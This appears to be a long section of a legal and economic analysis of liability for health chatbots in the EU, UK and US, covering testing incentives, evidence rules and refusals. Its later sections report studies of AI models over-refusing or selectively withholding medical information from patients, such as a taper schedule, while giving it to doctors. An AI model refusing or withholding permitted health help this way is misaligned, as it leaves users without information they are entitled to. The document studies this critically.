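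**Waivers and blame.** A company cannot use its terms to limit or exclude this liability, so a $100 cap or a clause about the user's "sole risk" would have no effect on the claim. A court may reduce the award if the woman was partly at fault, for example by ignoring pain that had not eased by evening, but not because a third party also made a mistake.

European law also treats the hospital chatbot differently. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) describes a case in which a defective heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The Court of Justice held that the hospital was a service provider outside the old directive, because it had only used someone else's product. But a company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as the manufacturer, and the hospital put its name on the chatbot. The injured user could then claim the whole loss from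 either the hospital or the developer of the defective model, and the two would divide it afterwards.

The chatbot that refused to answer gave her almost no information, so the exclusion in recital 13 would matter less. She would instead have to show that the public is entitled to expect an emergency warning from a system that openly declines medical questions.

### What remains without the AI Liability Directive

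If the Court of Justice agrees with Wagner, European users will depend mainly on national fault law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence and related presumptions of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal matters more for bad advice than for most dangerous software, because a user whose claim falls outside product liability also loses the help with proof that the new product liability rules provide.

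Claimants can still sue in contract or ordinary negligence. Wendehorst expects national courts to develop the fault rules themselves, easing the burden of proof and basing liability on duties in the EU's AI Act. In Germany, the result could be close to strict liability, but the law would develop country by country, with less certainty for everyone.

Politicians reopened the argument over AI liability in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation and the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also called the Act sufficient (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But although regulators can fine a company under the Act, it gives an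 injured person no right to damages. The recent debate has also centred on AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, so a new law might do little for people who received bad medical advice.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, argue that this lets developers avoid the rules with disclaimers, even when their products do the same things as regulated ones. They are right about the free chatbot, but the regulation also takes account of promotional material, so here too the linked product's advertising could undermine its disclaimer.

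A chatbot that counts as a medical device needs a clinical evaluation, a quality management system and monitoring after release. It will generally also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, which adds duties on data and risk management. A chatbot that is not a medical device is usually not high-risk either, so only the Act's general rules apply. These require the developer to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to show that its advice is clinically sound.

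The classification also affects compensation, because a claimant can obtain the presumption of defect by proving that the developer broke a mandatory safety rule, and a chatbot outside the device regime is subject to far fewer of these rules. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik would presume a medical purpose whenever software processes clinical-grade data and gives personalised health guidance. That would cover the linked product but not most uses of the free one. In June 2026 they noted that ChatGPT Health was not available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, and took this as a sign that developers expected trouble with regulators.

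### The United Kingdom

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs strict liability. The Act, which implemented the 1985 directive, defines a product as goods or electricity. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a case about faulty tax software, an appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program alone was not.

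Harry Lambert, a barrister who acts for claimants, thinks the law has changed. In Outer Temple's *The ChatBot will see you now*, he relies on *The Software Incubator*, a dispute about a sales agent's rights in which the EU's top court treated downloaded software as goods. The customer in that case paid for a permanent licence. A user of a free chatbot gets neither such a licence nor a copy of the program, so a judge could easily distinguish the case.

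Even if the Act applies, a product is defective only if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". Lambert expects judges to ask whether the software's error rate is abnormal, as they would for an artificial hip, and not whether it made a mistake. Warnings carry more weight under the Act than under the new directive.

Lambert therefore considers negligence the better claim. English courts traditionally excuse a doctor whose conduct a responsible body of doctors would support. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), however, Mr Justice Kerr observed that a pure diagnosis involves no weighing of risks and is either right or wrong. Lambert argues that a developer whose chatbot misreads a laboratory result could not defend the error as normal for language models. He compares a developer who relies on a general disclaimer to a surveyor who certifies a house as sound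 but tells the buyer to check the foundations.

His argument suits a misread test better than the headache case. The fault in that case was the advice to wait, which does involve weighing risks. Kerr also kept to the traditional test and found negligence under its exception for opinions that do not stand up to logic. A claimant must first establish that the developer owed her a duty of care, and no British court has decided whether a chatbot's developer owes one.

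The woman's claim could also fail on causation in England. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing because he would probably not have been cured anyway. The woman would lose for the same reason on the figures above. The developer could not use its terms of use as a defence, though, because British law does not let a business exclude liability to consumers for injuries caused by its negligence.

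Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A user in Belfast could therefore bring a strict liability claim, supported by the directive's presumptions, that a user in London could not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act, including how it treats software and AI. Its recommendations will become law only if Parliament legislates.

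## How liability rules affect safety testing

A developer that expects to pay for the injuries its chatbot causes has a reason to look for dangerous answers before users receive them. How strong that reason is depends on the liability rule and on how many injured people recover damages. Economists study these incentives with an accident model that builds on the idea behind Learned Hand's formula.

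In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand considered the precaution of keeping an attendant aboard the barge. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of the accidents that still happen.

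### When testing pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health chatbot seriously injures 200 users a year and that each injury costs $1 million. The developer could halve the injuries by spending $40 million a year to test the chatbot on thousands of descriptions of emergencies and correct the faults it found. This would reduce the total annual cost from $200 million to $140 million ($40 million for testing and $100 million for the remaining injuries), so testing is worthwhile for society.

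If every victim recovers her full loss, testing is also worthwhile for the developer. Under strict liability in the pure form economists use, the developer pays for every injury the chatbot causes, so testing cuts its costs from $200 million to $140 million. Under negligence, a developer that skips testing owes $200 million, while one that tests spends $40 million and owes nothing, provided courts accept the testing as reasonable care.

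Many victims recover nothing, though. Some never learn that the answer was wrong, and others cannot prove that it caused their injury. If *p* is the share of victims who recover, the yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

| Who bears the cost | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 200 | 140 |
| Developer under strict liability | 200*p* | 40 + 100*p* |
| Developer under negligence | 200*p* | 40 |

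If *p* is the share of victims who recover damages, testing saves the developer money under strict liability when 40 + 100*p* is less than 200*p*, so *p* must exceed 0.4. Under negligence, 40 must be less than 200*p*, so *p* need only exceed 0.2. If 30 per cent of victims recover damages, for example, the developer would spend $60 million without testing under either rule. With testing, it would spend $70 million under strict liability, so it would not test, but only $40 million under negligence, so it would test. Negligence gives the stronger incentive here because a careful developer owes nothing for the 100 injuries that testing cannot prevent.

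These results assume that the developer cares only about money, knows all the figures and can pay whatever it owes. They also assume that successful claimants receive exactly what they lost, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that testing does not change the share of victims who receive compensation. Finally, they assume that courts expect developers to test and can tell whether they did.

Shavell describes offsetting a low recovery rate by increasing the damages in the cases that succeed. If each victim suffers $1 million in harm and a quarter of them recover damages, awarding $4 million to each of those who recover would make the developer pay for the full harm. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but California reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, so they cannot routinely make up for all the victims who never sue.

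### Causation and hidden carelessness

The lower threshold for negligence assumes that a careless developer pays for all 200 injuries. But a negligence claimant must show that reasonable care would have prevented her own injury, and testing would have prevented only 100 of the 200. If courts could identify those 100 people, a careless developer would owe 100*p*, and the threshold would rise to 0.4, the same as under strict liability. Shavell mentions this narrower measure of harm but does not use it, mainly because courts often lack the information to calculate it.

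It may be impossible to tell which injuries testing would have prevented. Each of the 200 victims could then show only a 50 per cent chance that testing would have prevented her injury. The all-or-nothing rule requires more than 50 per cent, so the developer would pay nobody on the statistics alone. A developer that expects the probability to stay at or below that threshold has no financial reason to test, however many people it injures.

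Negligence also works badly if courts cannot distinguish good testing from bad. If the developer could run a superficial $5 million test that prevented no injuries but looked thorough to a judge, it would choose that cheap test under negligence and owe nothing. Under strict liability, the test would be a waste of money because the developer would still pay for the same injuries. Superficial testing is a serious concern for chatbots because an outsider can easily count the questions a company asked its model, but needs much more expertise to judge whether those questions were likely to expose dangerous advice.

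Courts can mistakenly find a careful company negligent. According to Shavell, a company that fears this tends to take more care than is worthwhile, because the extra care makes such a mistake less likely. In a health chatbot, the extra care might mean unnecessary refusals.

American product law falls between the two rules in the table. When a court weighs a design's risks against its benefits, a developer with a well-tested design may owe nothing for injuries that still occur, just as under negligence. The table's figures for strict liability would fit better if courts made developers pay for every dangerous answer. The claimants suing OpenAI have not asked for that, and their design claims require them to prove a defect.

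### Test results as evidence

The model also assumes that testing has no effect on who wins in court. But in American lawsuits, plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents before trial, and a test report showing that the chatbot missed a quarter of emergencies would help their case.

Safety testing can become unprofitable for a developer if its test records help victims recover damages. Under strict liability, if half of victims recover damages whether or not the developer tests, its costs might be $90 million a year with testing and $100 million without, so testing saves money. But if the test records enable 70 per cent of those still injured despite testing to recover damages, its costs with testing rise to $110 million. The developer would then save $10 million a year by not testing, although testing would prevent 100 injuries.

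Companies have faced a similar problem with computer security. American law keeps many communications with lawyers confidential, along with many documents prepared for a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers had come to dominate companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly because of their perceived ability to keep the findings confidential. Some lawyers told the researchers that they tried to prevent reports showing "significant or glaring vulnerabilities", according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. One law firm's blog suggested that companies consider having no investigative report. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* criticises this suggestion because it would make the investigation less useful to the company's own staff.

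An AI developer would find it harder to keep its testing confidential in this way. It tests models mainly to decide whether to release them, and courts usually do not protect documents that a company would have produced anyway. It also has to put results in writing if hundreds of engineers need them.

Avoiding tests is also legally risky, because a company can be liable for failing to warn of dangers it could have discovered, and a claimant's experts can test the chatbot themselves. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues worked with ten American lawyers on hypothetical cases about medical AI that doctors use. They recommend that developers, hospitals and doctors document legally relevant information wherever problems are likely. Their sample was small, but the advice makes sense under negligence, because a developer that found and corrected a fault can use the records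 to prove that it took care. The records are most damaging to a developer that found a fault and released the chatbot anyway.

### Later repairs and newer models

Companies often answer a complaint about an old model by pointing to a safer new one. OpenAI, for example, said that Samuel Nelson's conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Nelson's parents might want to use that fact to prove to a jury that OpenAI could have made the old version safer.

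In federal courts, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) applies when a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. The claimant cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters mainly wanted to avoid discouraging safety improvements. They also thought a repair was weak evidence of fault, and cited a Victorian judge's point that people who learn from experience were not necessarily foolish before.

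The rule still lets a claimant use a later improvement to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes this, or to challenge a witness's testimony. A developer that argues nobody could have built a safer chatbot in 2025 therefore risks letting the claimant introduce evidence about the one it released in 2026. It can avoid this by conceding that a safer design was feasible, but that would help the claimant with another part of her case.

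Rule 407 covers only measures that a company takes after the injury. Suppose the developer in the headache case had already given paying subscribers a model that recognised sudden headaches as emergencies, while the woman on the free plan still had the old one. The rule would not stop her from telling the jury about the better model. It also generally covers repairs but not the investigations that lead to them. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a manufacturer's post-accident analysis. So even if a developer can keep its new model out of evidence, the jury may still hear about the tests that showed it was needed.

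Developers often replace models for reasons such as speed or cost. Federal courts disagree about whether the rule excluding evidence of later safety measures covers changes unrelated to the claimant's injury. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two cases. In a 2021 case about hernia implants, an Ohio judge held that the rule applies only if the change and the injury are causally connected. In a 2007 case about a cooling device, a federal appeals court excluded a new warning label and called the maker's motive irrelevant. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach. Bexis, who writes for the defence side, prefers the appeals court's approach and says that most courts follow it. Under the Ohio approach, evidence of a new model that happened to give safer health advice would be admissible more often, though a judge could still exclude it as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

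California's rule is narrower, which matters because Scott Winters and the parents of Nelson and Bowen Wan all sued in the state's courts. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars evidence of later repairs only when it is used to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this does not cover strict liability. Ault was a passenger in an off-road vehicle that fell into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. The jury heard that the maker had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. Justice Mosk, writing for the court, thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep such evidence out of one trial. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court extended this reasoning to new warnings.

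In his *Ault* dissent, Justice Clark pointed out that car makers change hundreds of things each year, often to save money or attract buyers, and that a jury told about only one change may wrongly treat it as an admission of a defect. His objection is stronger for chatbots, since a new model can differ from the old one in almost every answer. A safer new model is still good evidence that a better design was possible, though it does little to show that the developer thought the old one was defective.

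Whether a chatbot is a product therefore affects which evidence a plaintiff can use, as well as which claims he can bring. If a California judge rejects Winters's strict liability claims, Winters also loses his easiest way of telling the jury about OpenAI's newer models. If both kinds of claim go to trial together, the judge can tell jurors to consider the newer models only for strict liability, but jurors may find that instruction hard to follow.

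### Developers who cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too readily. The problem is usually less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence they can avoid liability completely by taking care.

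The testing example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every victim recovers damages. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $140 million gains nothing by testing, because it would lose everything either way. Even after spending $40 million on testing, it would owe $100 million. Under negligence, any developer with more than $40 million can save the rest of its assets by testing.

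A developer's ability to pay damages matters particularly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model's numerical values so that anybody can run or modify it. Meta, which released the Llama 3 model used in the Oxford trial, could pay a very large judgment. A few volunteers who give such a model extra medical training could not, and a claimant may be unable to collect from a developer with no assets in her country. Testing before release is also more important for these models, because the developer cannot correct or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

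The claimant would then look for a deployer with money, such as a hospital or an app company that offers the model to patients. That could still lead to better testing, because a deployer that expects to pay damages has a reason to test the model or choose one that someone else has tested. If the claimant ran the model on her own computer, there would be no deployer to sue. The EU's new product liability rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product remains liable.

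Liability insurance can help compensate victims when a developer doesn't have enough money to pay them. It can also improve testing if insurers charge less to developers that test their systems well. But Shavell warns that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe what its customer does. A developer with few assets also may not buy much insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on such losses.

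Some companies may find that their liability insurance does not cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion would do little to change the incentive to test for a developer rich enough to pay damages itself, and might even strengthen it. A small company with an exclusion could go bankrupt, leaving the injured user with nothing. Before putting a chatbot on its website, a hospital would have good reason to ask the developer for test results or a promise to cover the hospital's losses.

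### When a doctor checks the answer

Liability can also encourage developers to improve something other than accuracy. Wei and colleagues model a doctor who must decide whether to follow an AI system's diagnosis. If the system gives no reasons, a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can share the blame with the manufacturer, but a doctor who overrules a correct one bears all the blame. If sharing the blame halves her liability, she minimises her expected liability by agreeing with the system as long as it is right more than a third of the time, even if her own judgement is much better.

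Wei and colleagues assume that a doctor is fully responsible for failing to spot a mistake if the system explains its reasoning. With a perfect explanation, even a moderately diligent doctor does better by checking the diagnosis than by always agreeing. The manufacturer also benefits, because most of the liability moves to the doctor. Wei and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer has more reason to improve a system's explanations than its accuracy once the system is accurate enough for regulators to certify it.

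The model's payoffs are hypothetical, and it assumes that doctors catch more errors when a system explains itself. It also does not describe consumer health chatbots, most of which no regulator has certified. The woman in the headache case could not have checked a medical explanation as a doctor would, and a fluent account of why her symptoms suggested migraine might only have made her more willing to wait. Courts that let developers shift responsibility to users by adding explanations would weaken the incentive to test without making anyone safer.

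### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices offer some evidence of how companies respond to liability. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied other implants, such as heart valves, whose makers also depended on large suppliers. After 1990, patenting of these implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices, as suppliers withdrew from the market. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

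Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. A developer that licenses its model to thousands of businesses might stop serving health companies if it had to pay for their mistakes. The comparison fits the hospital chatbot better than ChatGPT, because OpenAI directly serves the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT health questions and would lose far more by withdrawing. The study also relies on patents, which measure invention rather than safety, and it does not compare the lost devices with the injuries some might have caused.

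Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), is closer to the chatbot lawsuits because it concerns companies sued over their own products. It followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of new devices in the same category. Applications recovered afterwards, and the litigation did not harm the firm's other products.

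Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems, and firms filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. They also note that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the change as evidence. This casts some doubt on Mosk's view that a mass producer would improve its product anyway, although the study does not separate the effect of this advice from the other costs of being sued.

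Whether victims recover compensation may also depend on whether reports of problems are public. For about 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database. The researchers found that reports in the public database were associated with more lawsuits, but reports in the unpublished one were not. Chatbot developers hold most of the records of their own failures, so they may face fewer claims than the harm would justify and have less reason to test.

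It is hard to tell whether lawsuits have changed health testing at AI companies. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians, in May 2025, a year before Nelson's parents sued, so it cannot have been a response to their case. In March 2026, four months after seven other claimants had sued over suicides and delusions, the company adjusted one model to give fewer caveats, which a simple theory of deterrence would not predict.

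If OpenAI had expanded its health testing immediately after a lawsuit, the timing would be weak evidence that the lawsuit was the cause, because the company was also launching a health product and competing with Anthropic. A more convincing study would compare health testing with testing on subjects that had attracted no lawsuits, or compare developers that had been sued with similar ones that had not. OpenAI's internal documents could provide more direct evidence if they record why staff added or dropped particular tests.

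## How liability rules affect refusals

A developer can reduce the injuries it pays for by testing its system, but answering fewer health questions is cheaper. Users can sue if they follow a dangerous answer, but they rarely have a claim when a chatbot refuses to help, even if they end up worse off. A developer that considered only its legal bills would therefore refuse many questions that deserve a careful answer.

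### When the law requires help

The rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger can be harsh. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing* (1897), an eight-year-old boy wandered into a New Hampshire mill and crushed his hand in a machine. An overseer had told him to leave, but in a language he did not understand. The state's supreme court held that the mill had no duty to protect him.

The usual reasons for not requiring bystanders to rescue people don't fit a chatbot's developer very well. One is that a duty to rescue would burden people who did nothing to cause the danger. The other is that when a hundred bystanders could have helped, a court has no good way to choose which of them should pay. But a chatbot's developer invited the question, and nobody else received it.

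The rule has exceptions. A hospital must look after its patients, so the hospital chatbot in the headache case could not turn the woman away as freely as a general-purpose one could. Gringras builds his argument in *Defensive AI* on another exception, which covers people who start to help and do it carelessly. He cites *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a woman fell ill in a New York department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store owed her no medical care, but by moving her it had hidden her from anyone who might have called an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), New York's police had posted a guard at a school crossing for long enough that parents relied on the guard being there. One day the guard was absent and a car hit a child, and the city was liable.

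Both cases resemble a chatbot giving a bad answer more than one refusing to answer. A chatbot that reassures a worried user may keep her from seeking help, as the infirmary did, while a refusal sends her elsewhere. The user can also see that the chatbot has refused, unlike a parent at work, who cannot see that the crossing guard is missing.

Gringras accepts that a company is liable only for the services it chose to perform, and cites an Illinois decision, *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), for that limit. A developer whose chatbot declines all medical questions has chosen to perform none. He mainly objects to false reassurance, which removes the worry that would have sent the user to a doctor, but a flat refusal leaves that worry intact. Under the undertaking rule, a vague, comforting answer is therefore legally riskier than a complete one, and refusing is the least risky option.

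### One million questions

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its chatbot should answer one million health questions of a certain kind. In this invented example, answering them would bring users $5 million in benefits, such as saved appointments and better-managed illnesses, but wrong answers would cause $3 million in injuries. Refusing them all would bring no benefits and cause $1 million in injuries, because some people would wait too long for care. Society would therefore be $3 million better off if the chatbot answered, since answering has a net benefit of $2 million and refusing has a net loss of $1 million.

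In general, if *B* is the benefit of answering, *I*<sub>A</sub> the injuries from answering and *I*<sub>R</sub> the injuries from refusing, answering is better for society when

*B* > *I*<sub>A</sub> − *I*<sub>R</sub>

Here 5 is greater than 3 − 1. The developer does a different sum, because it collects only a small part of the $5 million. Suppose it earns $0.5 million from answering, which comes out of users' pockets and so adds nothing to society's total, and pays a share *p* of the injuries for which it is liable. In millions of dollars:

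| Who decides, and under which rule | Answering | Refusing | When refusing pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 2 | −1 | Never |
| Developer liable for answers only | 0.5 − 3*p* | 0 | *p* above 1/6 |
| Developer liable for answers and refusals | 0.5 − 3*p* | −*p* | *p* above 1/4 |
| Developer under negligence that counts users' benefits | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

The second row is close to the current legal position if courts apply strict liability to answers. If the developer has to pay for more than a sixth of the injuries, it refuses to answer, and society loses $3 million.

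Making developers liable for refusals as well only raises the threshold from a sixth to a quarter. If *p* is 1, the developer loses $2.5 million by answering and $1 million by refusing, so it still refuses. It would prefer to answer only if it earned more than $2 million from the answers. The developer now pays for all the injuries, whether it answers or refuses, but the benefits of answering still go to its users.

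A negligence rule can solve this problem because it lets a court count those benefits. Refusing is a precaution against wrong answers that would, on balance, prevent $2 million of injuries but cost users $5 million. Under Learned Hand's test, the burden of refusing exceeds the harm avoided, so a developer that answers is not negligent. It keeps its $0.5 million and owes nothing, provided it has also taken the cheaper precautions, such as telling people with warning signs to call an ambulance.

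That result depends on the court considering all one million questions, but a jury sees one injured person and none of the people the chatbot helped. If jurors decide that any seriously wrong answer must have been careless, negligence produces the result in the second row of the table. The example also leaves out competition. A chatbot that refuses health questions may lose users to a rival. Competition therefore raises what the developer earns by answering, which helps explain why most chatbots still answer health questions.

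### How often chatbots refuse

Flat refusals of ordinary medical questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages and counted a refusal only when the model declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 2 per cent in Zulu. By this measure, the chatbot's refusal in the headache case is unusual, although the count excludes vague answers.

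Other tests found far more refusals, but their questions were less like a patient's. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite harmful health requests as 31,920 harmless ones that still looked suspicious. On the 1,000 hardest, GPT-5 refused 66.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1 per cent. The first two rates are high partly because a question counted as hard only if at least ten of the 30 models had refused it. One of these questions asks for help "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Few patients would type that, and a sensible doctor might also decline to help. Still, the spread between models shows that refusal rates depend on developers' choices. Refusing less has a drawback, since the Qwen models also rejected fewer of the harmful requests than GPT-5 did.

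Some refusals have little to do with health advice. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model refused questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0 to 99.4 per cent. On two of these, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors, rather than in patient care. That pattern may be a side effect of safeguards against biological weapons, in which case changing the law on health advice would not remove it.

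### What chatbots leave out

A chatbot can also give a long answer that omits the most important advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 real cases in which a generalist, such as a family doctor, had asked a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 altered versions. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. Depending on the model, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test.

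The researchers also found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than the advice of the worst model. This is useful evidence for *I*<sub>R</sub>, the harm from refusing, though it probably overstates that harm for consumers. These patients had problems difficult enough for their doctors to consult a specialist, and a user whom a chatbot refuses to help may still phone a nurse. General-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, so a claimant could argue that some of the omissions were easy to prevent.

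An omission might come from ignorance or deliberate caution. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tried to separate the two by asking the same models about the same problem twice, once as a patient and once as a doctor. In one pair, a patient has taken a sedative for years and has ten days of pills left. Her psychiatrist has retired, a new one cannot see her for six weeks, and her family doctor will not prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she asks how to taper. Claude Opus refused to give her a schedule in all five graded replies, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked about such a patient.

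Across 22 such pairs, all five models that Gringras could compare left out more for the patient. The average difference was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 according to a second AI judge. On a checklist of what a good answer should include, the models scored 13.1 percentage points lower for patients on items likely to trigger safety training, such as a taper schedule. There was no significant difference on the other items. This suggests that the models withheld information selectively, since ignorance alone would not explain the pattern.

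The study has several weaknesses as evidence in court. Gringras wrote the scenarios himself to create a conflict between safety and helpfulness, and kept only those that had made at least four models cautious in trial runs, so the results do not apply to ordinary questions. Besides who was asking, the two versions of each case differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail. The judge behind the 0.38 figure was itself a Claude Opus model, and the second judge's scores showed almost no gap for Claude Opus (0.06) and a large one for Meta's Llama 4 (0.83). Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps. The data did not support this, though a comparison of only five models could easily have missed such a pattern.

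In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that this gap gives claimants an unusually easy design claim, because the product already has a safer alternative and the developer need only give patients what it gives doctors. He compares a company that knows its system withholds life-saving facts to Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), where a California appeal court allowed punitive damages over a fuel tank that Ford knew was dangerous.

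The taper example shows where the argument is weak. Claude Opus warned the patient against stopping suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency and suggested several people who might extend her prescription, so it did not abandon her. In its replies to the psychiatrist, it said that a ten-day taper was unsafe or had no evidence behind it. If it had sent the patient a schedule anyway and she had suffered a seizure, her family could have brought a suit much like the one over Bowen Wan's epilepsy drug. A developer that withholds a schedule for that reason is also in a better position than a car maker that saves money on a fuel tank.

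Gringras's argument is much stronger for the woman with the headache, because she did not need a treatment plan that only a doctor could supervise. If the same chatbot would have told a doctor that her symptoms required emergency care, it could have told her to go to hospital.

### Partial answers

OpenAI now trains its models to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. The older approach taught models to judge the user's intentions, and Yuan and colleagues show that it could work poorly. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same information about setting off fireworks at a distance in two different wordings. It answered the technical-sounding version in full and refused the other.

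To test the new method, OpenAI trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training, and drew on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained to give partial answers was more helpful, and its mistakes were less serious. It was also safer on questions that could have a good or bad purpose, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. OpenAI was testing its own method, mainly on dangerous requests, so the size of the improvement for ordinary health questions is unknown.

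GPT-5 had this training, yet it refused two-thirds of Zhang and colleagues' hardest questions. They counted refusals by searching each reply for typical refusal phrases, which may explain part of the result, because partial answers often begin by saying what the model cannot do. When they had another model rate the replies for usefulness, GPT-5 scored well.

Suppose the developer could instead give partial answers to the million questions, and that these would give users $4 million in benefits, cause $0.8 million in injuries and earn the developer $0.4 million. Society would gain $3.2 million, more than from full answers. If the developer is liable only for answers, it now refuses only when *p* is above a half. If it is liable for refusals as well, it never prefers to refuse, because even when *p* is 1, partial answers cost it $0.4 million and refusals cost it $1 million. Liability for refusals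 could not keep the developer giving full answers, but it works when the developer can give safer, partial ones.

### What doctors do when patients can sue

Doctors have faced a similar incentive for decades, and many respond with defensive medicine, which is care they give or withhold mainly to avoid being sued. Economists call it positive when a doctor orders extra tests and negative when she avoids risky procedures, as *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* explains. In a 2012 survey in Chicago, cited in *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*, 96 per cent of residents (doctors in specialist training) said they had ordered extra measures of little clinical value, and 43 per cent said they sometimes withheld risky services or avoided risky patients.

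*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines how much care changes when patients cannot sue, which surveys cannot show. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, as can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Patients who choose military hospitals may differ from those who do not, so the study used the closure of base hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. It found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. An interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, attributes much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

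The study supports the idea that liability makes advisers too cautious, but the effect was modest, and the study measured extra medical care rather than refusals. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to an unnecessary test is unnecessary advice to see a doctor. Such advice protects the developer and costs it nothing, but the user pays for the appointment.

Developers may be more tempted than doctors to refuse. A doctor who drops a patient mid-treatment risks a claim for abandonment, and she usually earns less by turning work away. A developer faces no such claim from a stranger, and one change to a model can turn away millions of people. On the other hand, a company may care less than a doctor about the unpleasantness of a lawsuit, which leads doctors to practise defensively even though insurance pays most malpractice awards.

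### What users do after a refusal

Refusing to answer may be the safest course if the user then goes to a doctor, but it may be worse than giving an imperfect answer if they go to an internet forum. Some critics of blanket refusal acknowledge that no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, where users turn afterwards, or whether they end up better or worse off.

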